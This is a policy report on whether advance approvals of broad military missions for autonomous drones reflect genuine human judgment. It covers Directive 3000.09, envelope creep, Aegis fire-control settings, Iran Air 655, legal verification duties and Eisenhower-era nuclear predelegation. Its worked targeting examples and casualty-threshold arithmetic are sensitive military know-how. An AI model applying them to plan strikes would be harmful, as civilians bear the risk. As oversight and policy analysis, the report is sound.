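# Approving broad military missions in advance: considered judgment or rubber stamp?

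## What is being approved, and what would count as judgment

Armed forces often approve the use of force before anyone knows exactly what the target will be. A commander, or a civilian above the commander, approves a mission and sets its limits, and the people who carry it out then attack within those limits without asking again. Weapons that select their own targets extend this practice to machines. They also make it harder to avoid, because a headquarters cannot review several hundred drone attacks one at a time, and enemy jamming may cut the radio link it would need to do so. The United States is reorganising its drone forces, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a single new headquarters for them to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. It is an open question whether advance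 approvals reflect considered judgment, and whether they still do after the twentieth renewal.

Take an invented request. At one in the morning a staff officer brings a general a one-page plan to release forty armed drones over enemy-held farmland, with these limits:

- area: a rectangle of 30 by 20 kilometres;
- duration: 02:00 to 08:00;
- targets: mobile rocket launchers, and the trucks that reload them;
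- force: one small warhead per drone, so forty attacks at most;
- risk to civilians: no attack where the onboard software expects more than two civilian deaths.

The staff expect jamming, so the drones will not call back before they attack. If the general signs, the next human decision comes at 08:00.

Those five limits make up a mission envelope, within which a force may act without asking again. The general is the approving official, the commander or civilian whose consent brings a mission envelope into force or renews it. The last item on the page is a civilian casualty threshold, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or, as here, is forbidden.

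In approving the mission, the general approves a rule that the drones will apply to vehicles and farmhouses nobody on her staff has seen. If she were approving a single strike, she could look at one launcher in one orchard and ask about the farmhouse next to it. She is also accepting consequences that the text in front of her doesn't state. The casualty threshold applies to each attack, so forty attacks at the limit would mean eighty expected civilian deaths. The roads are empty at 02:00, but by 07:00 there will be farm lorries on them, and a few will look much like reload trucks. The general has to anticipate that traffic six hours earlier, whereas an official approving one strike at 07:00 would see it.

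### Who approves what

The general makes her request under existing rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where, against whom and how a force may use its weapons. The United States has standing rules of engagement that apply unless other rules supersede or supplement them. They deal chiefly with self-defence, and allow a unit to respond to a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. For a particular operation, senior authorities add supplemental rules that loosen or tighten the standing ones. These authorities may, for example, give very broad advance approval by declaring an enemy force hostile, which allows troops to attack its members on identification alone, without waiting for a threat.

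Strike authority is the power to approve an attack on a target. A military assigns it to a set rank and sometimes delegates it to lower ranks, often based on the civilian casualty threshold. For example, a colonel may approve attacks below the threshold, while anything above it goes to a general or a minister. Raising the threshold therefore moves decisions down the ranks, as an order delegating them would, although nobody's formal authority has changed.

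Military staffs also distinguish planned targeting from short-notice targeting. In planned targeting, analysts and lawyers examine a known target over days, and the attack goes onto a schedule. Short-notice targeting covers targets found after the schedule has closed, and people make the same checks in minutes or skip some. A mission envelope fits neither description well. The general's staff can plan it at leisure, but whatever care they take goes into the two target types. Every launcher the drones find will be a short-notice target, and no person will check it.

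The most compact version of the arrangement is in air defence, where a commander can order any of three settings with two words. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Changing from tight to free therefore makes unidentified aircraft permitted targets. All these practices draw on mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and leaving the method to them.

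### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on weapons that select their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The latest known public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

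Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The glossary does not define "appropriate levels". Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that its controls, doctrine and training have been shown to make such judgment possible. A weapon can meet all these requirements even if the officer who approves its use barely reads the request. The standard for the people who authorise or operate the weapon is looser. They must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

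The wording is firmer on time and place. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, pointed out that the limit on area was new; the 2012 version limited only time. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reads the new paragraph as a bar on fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He is right that it requires bounds, but it sets no maximum. A commander could intend six hours over some farmland or six weeks over a whole province and satisfy it either way.

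The general's forty drones would count as autonomous weapons under the directive, because once activated they can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. "Mobile rocket launchers" would not count as a specific group, because under the 2023 text the term covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Scharre thought this was the most significant clarification in the document.

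Because the drones are autonomous, three senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. But the review covers a type of weapon, quite possibly years before anyone uses it, so the officials will not see the plan on the general's desk.

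Under one provision of the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved version that they fall outside what the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, a series of small changes can eventually require a new review. The directive has no similar provision for missions. As long as the weapon stays within its approved uses, no clause requires anyone else to review the general's tenth and widest renewal.

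The directive also leaves a large gap because it covers only weapon systems. It excludes most decision-support systems, the software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to accept or reject. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise this omission and trace it to a presumption that such software preserves human judgment because it only shapes the use of force and does not carry it out. Oddly, the directive covers a weapon system that cues possible targets to its operator but not a program that does the same job on a headquarters server.

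That matters for mission envelopes because a program of this kind may have drafted the request. It could have proposed the rectangle, suggested the two target types and supplied the casualty estimates. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in which an analyst picks a target from a ranked list, learns that it is about to move, and asks the software for new strike options. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and comes with a new estimate of harm to civilians. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target will escape against the added danger to civilians, using figures from the software that proposed the strike.

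The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year afterwards. Senator Gallego (2026), in a letter to the secretary about the risks of a hurried rewrite, dates the order to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. No new text seems to have become public by early December 2026. Gallego asked how the department would reduce the danger if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His question had some basis, because the order lists respect for the chain of command and for "operational authorities" among the update's purposes but does not contain the phrase "human judgment". An official could respect the chain of command and still sign every request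 without reading it. Members of Congress have also proposed their own bills to change the directive.

### Two separate worries

People who distrust broad approvals tend to confuse two complaints, rubber-stamping and envelope creep. An official rubber-stamps a request when they would have approved it whatever its merits, and this can happen the first time the general signs. Envelope creep only happens over a series of approvals or reinterpretations, when they widen the mission envelope without anyone deciding on the total change.

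Suppose the general renews her envelope ten times, and each time the staff ask for a tenth more area and a tenth more time, so that no single request looks remarkable. After the tenth renewal, the area has grown from 600 square kilometres to about 1,560, and the window from six hours to more than fifteen. Area multiplied by time, a rough measure of how much civilian life the drones pass over, has gone up 6.7 times. This is creep if nobody ever compared the last envelope with the first and decided that the difference was justified. Creep can also happen without any change of wording, as when "trucks that reload them" comes to mean any truck parked near a launcher, and later any truck of the same model.

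Rubber-stamping and creep can each occur without the other. A general who signs an identical page every night without reading it is rubber-stamping, but there is no creep because the limits never change. Another general may read each renewal closely, trim some and refuse others, and still allow creep because she compares each request only with the one before. Widening the limits is not always creep. If the enemy disperses its launchers and the general decides to triple the area after comparing it with the original limits, that isn't creep because she has considered the total change, though her decision may be wrong.

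Rubber-stamping and creep need different remedies. Giving the approving official more time and better briefings might stop rubber-stamping without addressing creep. A rule that every renewal must state the total change since the first approval would address creep, but an inattentive official could still rubber-stamp the renewal.

### Four questions to put to every approval

In this report, a decision counts as genuine judgment if the answer to four questions is yes: Did the person deciding know what they were approving? Did they have time to weigh it? Could they have refused? Would they have refused a bad request?

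- Knowledge: did the official know what the approval would allow? For the general this includes the eighty deaths, the morning traffic, and how often the drones' software takes a farm lorry for a reload truck.
- Time: could the official weigh the request before the moment for deciding passed? An hour may be enough for a one-page plan if the staff have done honest work beforehand, and far too little if she has to find the problems herself.
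- Power to refuse: was "no" a real option? A general may have every formal right to refuse and still find the drones fuelled, the infantry attack timed to follow them, and her own superior asking why she is holding things up.
- Sensitivity to the merits: would a worse request have met a different answer?

An approval is a rubber stamp if it fails on sensitivity, which can happen even when the official has ample information, plenty of time and complete authority. The other three can fail even when sensitivity does not. A general with ten minutes might still have refused a plan to attack a hospital, so her signature was not automatic, but she might not have noticed the farm lorries. Many real approvals probably fall, like hers, somewhere between a rubber stamp and genuine judgment.

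Sensitivity is also the hardest of the four to establish, because it depends on how the official would have responded to a request that nobody made. An unbroken run of approvals proves little, since a careful staff may have stopped the bad requests before they reached the official. The direct method is a seeded test, which places a deliberately defective request among real ones to see whether the official catches it.

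When the request comes from software, judgment can go wrong in two known ways. One is automation bias, where people rely too much on automated advice and so follow advice that is wrong or miss something the system failed to flag. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it particularly where a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and operations move fast. The other is algorithm aversion, where people reject automated advice that is correct. An official prone to it may refuse sound requests, so even a record with many refusals does not prove that the official exercised judgment.

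### Evidence by analogy

No public record covers an autonomous force run wholly by mission envelope, so all the evidence on how such approvals work comes from analogous practices that share only some features of the general's request.

Among machines, air defence systems come closest to the general's case. Scharre notes that the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot both have modes with varying levels of autonomy. Their crews decide in advance what the system may fire at, but these systems mostly face aircraft and missiles, and seldom have to tell a reload truck from a farm lorry. US plans for counterterrorism strikes resemble the general's case in another way. Officials approved limits for a whole country and left individual strikes to others, and the limits came up for revision, but people rather than machines carried out the strikes. The most serious example of advance approval is the nuclear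 authority that presidents granted to commanders, but no commander ever used it, so it can only show how officials wrote and guarded the limits.

Self-defence rules are useful mainly for studying reinterpretation, because governments have stretched them without rewriting them. The wars in Gaza and Iran involve decision-support systems and very large numbers of targets, and a person still nominally approves the strikes. Experiments on automation bias can directly measure how much people's decisions depend on the merits, but they test cadets and members of the public rather than generals. Search warrants and surveillance orders have nothing to do with weapons, but there are counts of how many requests were refused.

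In most of the military cases, people carried out the missions within the approved limits, and people can hold their fire when an order fits the situation badly. A pilot who sees children beside the truck may decide not to shoot, and the official who approved the mission may never learn that it nearly killed them. The drones over the farmland will hold fire only in situations their designers foresaw. Even if the record with human crews looks tolerable, the same approval may therefore work less well with machines.

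## Mission command and Aegis: deciding before the fight

A defender of the general's one-page plan would argue that an official who sets limits before the fight, with time to think and advisers in the room, often judges better than one who approves each shot in the middle of a battle. Armies have relied on approving attacks in advance for well over a century, and the US Navy has built warships around the practice since the 1980s.

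### Orders that leave the method open

The army tradition began in Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806, reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if they could act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, promoted a method called *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". A commander gave a subordinate a goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and let the subordinate decide the rest. Moltke thought that a commander who kept intervening made his subordinates ineffective and took on more work than he could finish. The German army wrote the method into its regulations in 1888.

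The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the doctrine manual that includes this history, bases the American version on the similar premise that nobody in a war knows enough to make every important decision, or could keep up with them all. So the commander writes a statement of intent, ideally no longer than a short paragraph, which usually covers the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the desired end result. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Subordinates may improvise only in ways that serve this intent.

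The manual's term for this is disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, then act on their own judgment and report when they can. If they can't reach their commander, or a fleeting opportunity would pass before an answer came, they must depart from their orders. Whereas a mission envelope only permits actions, mission command also requires subordinates acting within their limits to notice when an order has stopped making sense.

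Grant's orders to Sherman in the American Civil War show that a commander can consider a broad mission carefully before approving it. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the Confederacy's means of making war as much as he could. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan as early as possible. Six days later Sherman sent one, along with his own account of what Grant wanted, which included keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant was approving months of decisions that he would never see, but he could check before the campaign opened whether Sherman had understood him. However, the passages that the Army quotes contain no limit on harm to civilians, so a commander can approve a mission after careful thought without restricting that harm.

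The manual sets demanding conditions for delegating this much. Its seven principles include competence, mutual trust and shared understanding. Trust takes time and comes mostly from shared experience, and shared understanding fades unless people keep talking. Commanders should give more freedom to subordinates whose judgment they have seen in practice. How tightly they control subordinates should also depend on the level of training and the legal and ethical ambiguity of the task, among other things. Commanders remain responsible after they delegate authority, and they have to keep checking on the work. By the Army's standard, then, the breadth of an approval should depend on what the approving official knows about whoever will carry it out.

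Mission command has been less consistent in practice. While the Army was preparing the 2019 manual, Army general Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis.

### How a captain programs a ship

Aegis is the nearest thing to mission command for machines. It links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and its radar can handle more than 100 targets at once (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021). Under defined conditions, it can attack without a person pulling the trigger for each shot (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026).

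The radar detects an object, and computers merge the data from several sensors into one "track", a running record of where the object is and how it is moving. The combat system then compares the track with rules that the crew entered beforehand. Sailors call these rules doctrine statements, which take the form "if a track meets these conditions, respond in this way". *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Department of Defense specification for ships' combat systems, describes the same function, in which the crew enter doctrine by hand to select and adjust the system's automatic reactions to threats.

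An invented statement for a ship off a hostile coast might read: engage any track that is within 30 kilometres, below 100 metres, faster than 250 metres a second, heading for the ship and giving no friendly reply to an electronic identification signal. The speed condition rules out helicopters, and also airliners below 100 metres, which are taking off or landing and so fly much too slowly. But a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, coming home low and fast, meets every condition. A captain and her officers can find that flaw in harbour and correct it by marking out a return corridor and requiring a person's consent to fire on anything inside it.

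Aegis also lets the captain choose how much consent to keep. Scharre, in his 2018 book *Army of None*, lists four settings:

- Manual: a person directs the engagement.
- Semi-Auto: the system prepares part of the engagement, and a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the system prepares more of it, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
- Auto-Special: the system fires at any track that meets the conditions unless a person stops it.

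Auto-Special is the only setting that reduces the crew's part to a veto, and the veto is useful only if the crew has time to use it. Different settings can apply to different threats at the same time. For example, a captain might reserve Auto-Special for missiles skimming the waves and require a person's decision for anything that could be an aircraft. Choosing the rule and permitting the shot are distinct acts of command, even when one officer does both. Landis (2001) lists "select doctrine" and "authorize firing" as separate functions in a chart of an Aegis missile test.

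The argument for choosing in advance is mostly about time. A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and first shows on radar 27 kilometres away arrives in 90 seconds, and the ship's own missile needs part of that time to reach it. Whoever decides in those seconds is afraid and has a narrow view. A captain who writes the statement a week earlier can ask what else flies like such a missile, test the rule against simulated traffic and hear an officer object. She has much more knowledge, time and power to refuse than she would in the fight, and these are three of the four questions that define genuine judgment. Because she is also aboard the ship, she has reason to write the rule carefully, but also to make it broad.

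### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airfield served both airliners and military jets. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgment. That simplifies events a little. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. In the ship's control room, sailors reported that it was descending towards them, and one of them had read a military code and reported an F-14 fighter. Fogarty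 thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. He also recommended finding a way to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the equipment's design had not helped the crew see what the computers had recorded.

This is powerful evidence for those who favour deciding beforehand. The airliner was about 4,000 metres up and flying at roughly 200 metres a second, so it would have failed both the height and the speed conditions of the invented statement above, however frightened the people in the control room were.

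But the crew's other reasons for suspicion were accurate. The aircraft had taken off from a field that military jets used, it was closing on the ship, and it did not answer radio warnings. A captain could easily have written a doctrine statement in advance based on those three facts, and Aegis would then have applied it to correct data and killed the same 290 people. The shootdown is good evidence that people under stress misread instruments, but much weaker evidence that the rules they write when calm will be good.

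The data can also be wrong. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on American F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea and shot one down. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes an investigation that found stale and missing identification displays and repeated losses of the data link between ships and aircraft. The sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working. Under those conditions, a rule that treats the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of hostility makes a display failure grounds for firing. A careful doctrine statement therefore needs a condition that ends the automatic setting when the ship's identification equipment is unreliable.

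### Weights that a commander can sign

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wants to extend this kind of advance decision far beyond ships. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons to fight on land within the Geneva Conventions, but he has since changed his mind. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, he observes that a person approving a strike already weighs confidence in the identification against time pressure, or military effect against civilian harm. He proposes that commanders assign weights to these values, which a trained AI system would then apply. The system would log the weights, and the commander who set them would answer for the results. Others could audit the logged weights, whereas nobody can reconstruct a decision that a frightened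 person made in three seconds.

His case on accountability is strong, but it is less clear that a commander would know what she was approving. Imagine that the general's drones score each attack by multiplying the value of a launcher, set at 10, by the probability that the object is one, then subtracting 4 for each expected civilian death. They attack if the score is above zero. At 90 per cent confidence, they will attack if expected civilian deaths are below 2.25. A staff officer then suggests raising the value of a launcher to 12, because the enemy has been firing more rockets, and lowering the penalty to 3. Both changes look moderate, but together they raise the limit to 3.6 deaths, an increase of 60 per cent. A general who saw only the weights could approve that increase without realising it. She would need to see the deaths that each version allows, preferably in worked cases, such as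 a launcher near a farmhouse.

Omand wants the weights to stay adaptive, like rules of engagement, which allows envelope creep. But his log would make the creep easy to measure if someone compared the latest entry with the first.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, makes a related argument about what people should do once the shooting starts. He imagines soldiers with a vague report of a threat involving a white van. Any rule for when to fire on vans must balance the risk of missing attackers against the risk of killing civilians. He thinks commanders should set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because individuals under pressure will each strike it differently. Operators would then watch for patterns, such as engagements drifting from what the designers expected, and step in when the system as a whole seemed to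 be failing, rather than serve as the last check on each attack.

If the general's drones normally mistake a farm lorry for a reload truck in one attack out of fifty, a fault might raise that to one in ten tonight. With all forty drones attacking, a monitor who halts the mission at the third mistake would catch the fault on about 78 per cent of such nights and raise a false alarm on about 5 per cent of normal ones. Those rates are respectable, but the monitor would act only after the drones had hit three lorries, and would need to see what they hit, when the staff expect jamming to cut the link. Watching for patterns can therefore protect people on later nights better than it protects the first three drivers.

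### What forty drones lack

Soldiers can fill in what an order leaves out because they share a background with their commander. A sergeant sent to destroy rocket launchers has had similar training to the general who sent him, lives under the same law, and has probably heard her talk about what she would not want him to hit. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, a Small Wars Journal essay on Army culture, repeats the view that German *Auftragstaktik* is more a "cultural philosophy" than a doctrine of command and control.

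Some of the Army's conditions have rough equivalents for a machine. Testing can establish competence at a defined task, and a long record of good results can justify a kind of trust. Shared understanding is harder to replace. A drone running a capable language model might restate the general's intent as neatly as Sherman restated Grant's, but Grant had more than a letter to judge by. The drones in the general's plan have only the written limits and the software's criteria for identifying a launcher. They cannot take on the duty to depart from an order that no longer fits the situation. When approving the mission, the general must therefore exercise the judgment that a sergeant would have supplied on the spot, which makes the approval a more demanding decision than a mission order of the same length to soldiers.

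Aegis avoids much of this difficulty because a missile's path toward the ship identifies it as a threat. Michael Carey favours advance decisions and thinks approving each attack can no longer be a main safeguard, but he objects further to the naval model in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people for each machine, so its captain has time to pick the right program. A swarm of attack drones may need a different program from one block to the next. At 30 metres a second, one of the general's drones would cross the long side of her rectangle in under 17 minutes, and might pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty fields on the way. A program strict enough for the village would make the drone much less useful over the fields. Changing programs by radio requires a link that jamming is likely to cut.

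Carey proposes loading the changes before launch. Commanders would divide the map into cells, rate the risk in each, and limit what a drone may do alone there and for how long. The drone would apply these limits using its own clock and navigation, and switch to its most restrictive mode when a time limit expired. The general could use this tonight, for example by giving the drones full freedom over the northern fields until 05:00 and none near the main road at any hour. This would be a better approval than one rectangle for six hours, because it would make her think about each place separately. It still depends on somebody knowing where the civilians will be. If a column of refugees enters an "empty" cell at 03:00, the drones will go on treating it as empty. Carey concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work".

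The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, reaches a similar position using the air-defence settings of weapons hold, tight and free. It would reserve the looser settings for places where targets are easy to tell from civilians, such as the Taiwan Strait when there is little civilian shipping, and would put a city like Tehran under weapons hold. Most of the difficult cases fall between those examples. On the general's farmland, telling targets from civilians is fairly easy at 02:00 but hard by 07:00, and her envelope covers both times.

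### The duty to verify

The laws of war also make it hard to decide everything at 01:00. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law imposes the same duty. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the duty applies to the particular object a weapon is about to hit, so nobody can fulfil it for a whole category. In his example, which also fits the general's plan, establishing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry.

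Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object in the sights is that target. Before take-off, the general can settle the legal status of launchers and set the level of certainty required before the software attacks. The other tasks cannot be finished until a drone finds something.

How much this matters depends on the weapon. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and dives on enemy radars that switch on. It recognises them by their signal, and sending that signal is what makes them hostile radars, so once the signal matches there is little left to judge separately. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition whose software learns what a type of target looks like. Appearance is only indirect evidence of the facts that matter in law. The general's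 drones also identify targets by appearance, and they could mistake a tarpaulin over a frame for a launcher.

Lawyers disagree about whether verification must be complete before launch. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete it by then. The general would then struggle to sign lawfully, since she has seen none of the targets. Sari thinks the duty continues after launch and that the weapon can perform part of it, but that the people who planned the attack remain answerable for whether the weapon is able to. On his reading, she can sign lawfully, but verification must continue after she signs.

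The same problem affects the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can make this comparison until there is a specific target. The general's limit of two deaths per attack is a crude attempt to make it in advance, because it allows as many deaths for an empty reload truck as for a loaded launcher about to fire on a town. Sari sees three possible solutions. First, people can make the comparison during the mission, which slows the attack and needs a radio link. Second, the machine can make it, though he thinks current systems do this too poorly. Third, designers can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which amounts to lowering the general's limit from two to zero. That would make her approval much easier to defend but her drones much less useful, and it would still not address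 damage to empty farmhouses.

### Deciding for a future illness

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" modelled on the advance care directives that emerged in medicine in the 1970s. Those let patients refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later became unable to speak for themselves. A commander would sign an advance control directive, authorising what an autonomous system may do outside her sight, only after working with the system in training and simulation. Designers would slow down fast engagements so that she could follow each decision, and speed up long patrols so that she stayed attentive.

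The medical comparison sets a useful standard for consent. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with an expert team than if it rests on a single talk. A signature obtained with misleading or partial information may not count as the patient's decision at all. Devitt argues that a commander likewise has not really decided if her staff gave her selected facts to get a plan through. The general who had only one page to go on at one in the morning would have trouble meeting that standard.

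Devitt acknowledges, though, a wealth of evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness near the end of life changes quickly, and even a good conversation rarely covers the combination of conditions that the patient ends up with. She thinks weapons may be easier to plan for, because designers can restrict them to a few functions and machines do not reconsider what was agreed. The second point seems to count against her proposal as much as for it. When a directive fits badly, a doctor and a relative at the bedside can see that the patient was imagining some other illness, but nobody is beside the drone to notice a similar mismatch.

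Patients also risk their own lives, whereas the general risks other people's. Devitt replies that a commander personally risks legal responsibility and the lasting distress of having caused wrongful deaths. That gives the general a motive to be careful, but the farmers still have no say in the decision.

The medical experience may support keeping advance approvals narrow. A patient who refuses one named treatment leaves her doctors little to interpret, while one who writes "no heroic measures" leaves them almost everything. An order to attack a single model of radar while it is transmitting resembles the refusal of a named treatment, while an order to attack "mobile rocket launchers, and the trucks that reload them" is closer to "no heroic measures."

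## Nuclear weapons authority granted in advance, 1957 to 1968

President Dwight Eisenhower took two and a half years to approve an arrangement that let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him. They could do so if an attack left no time to ask or cut them off from Washington. Without this arrangement, which historians call predelegation, a Soviet strike that killed the president might have delayed or prevented any retaliation. John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson inherited it, so its history also shows what officials do with an advance approval that someone else designed.

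Harry Truman had kept nuclear decisions to himself. In 1948 he refused even to hand the weapons over to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*. That began to change in March 1956, when the government's main statement of security policy included a sentence under which the president would determine any authorisation "given in advance", as quoted by Wellerstein (2020) in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*. A month later Eisenhower let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft.

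On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorisation, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A week earlier, the State Department officials Smith and Bowie had recommended accepting the plan for retaliation (*Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1957). But the new authorisation had no force yet. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council (the president's forum for security policy), explained in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the Defense Department first had to write detailed instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and the president had to approve them.

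The commanders' instructions were not ready until late 1959, according to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The archive, a private research centre, obtained the documents through years of requests and appeals, and officials blacked out long passages in many of them.

### The limits

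The clearest short account of the limits dates from September 1964. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, wrote it after Johnson had approved an updated version that he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, described four situations:

| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
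|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, calling for retaliation | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
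| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, by every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where a nuclear explosion would hit only military forces, high in the air or out at sea. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons there was a much less serious decision than one that would destroy cities. The general's casualty threshold follows a similar idea, though Eisenhower set his limit largely by place rather than by a number.

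The authority went to the heads of several commands, including the European and Atlantic commands and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles. The public record contains little about how much force they were permitted to use. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* describes a February 1957 draft that restricted any use to the size and number of weapons and the military targets that were "necessary", and required an immediate report to the president. The word "necessary" leaves much to the commander's judgment, as "appropriate levels" does in Directive 3000.09.

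Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, found that the instructions mostly drew no line between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have started a nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in central Europe.

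The instructions also had to cover cases where a commander could not tell what had happened. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* required the head of the Strategic Air Command to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had struck the continental United States.

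The Atlantic commander's version was weaker on this point. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that he had to use all available means to find out whether an attack had occurred, but could assume that one had once he established that communications were impossible. The censored lines around this passage may contain further checks. He also had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them on the way to their targets, which gave him some time to discover a mistake.

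### What Eisenhower questioned

On 27 June 1958 Eisenhower reviewed draft instructions with senior officials from the State and Defense departments. Giving the authority to a "local commander", he said, "would be getting pretty far out", although he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that allied governments would learn of the instructions and restrict the use of nuclear weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one.

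State and Defense had disagreed about whether commanders defending US forces abroad should be bound by agreements with the host country. Eisenhower decided at the meeting that they should, which changed the draft. As far as the record shows, he paid less attention to whether he should give up control at all. Lay recorded that Dulles raised the political advantage of keeping the decision with the president but did not press the point.

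Lay then compared the revised draft with the 1957 authorisation, clause by clause, in September 1958. This is the kind of comparison that can catch envelope creep, and he found several places where the drafters had loosened or stretched the original:

- One paragraph had required the consent of the country whose territory was involved. The new version required only compliance with "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", so where no agreement called for consent, a commander might not need it.
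- An attack had to be a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat. Yet one of the examples was a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port.
- A commander could assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Soviet bloc. Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country might have sent it.
- Commanders defending their forces could strike attacking units inside Soviet-bloc territory. With long-range weapons, Lay noted, this might amount to retaliation.

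He also questioned the phrase "within effective enemy striking range of the United States", which he suspected meant little once missiles could cross oceans. New Soviet weapons could widen that limit even if the text stayed the same.

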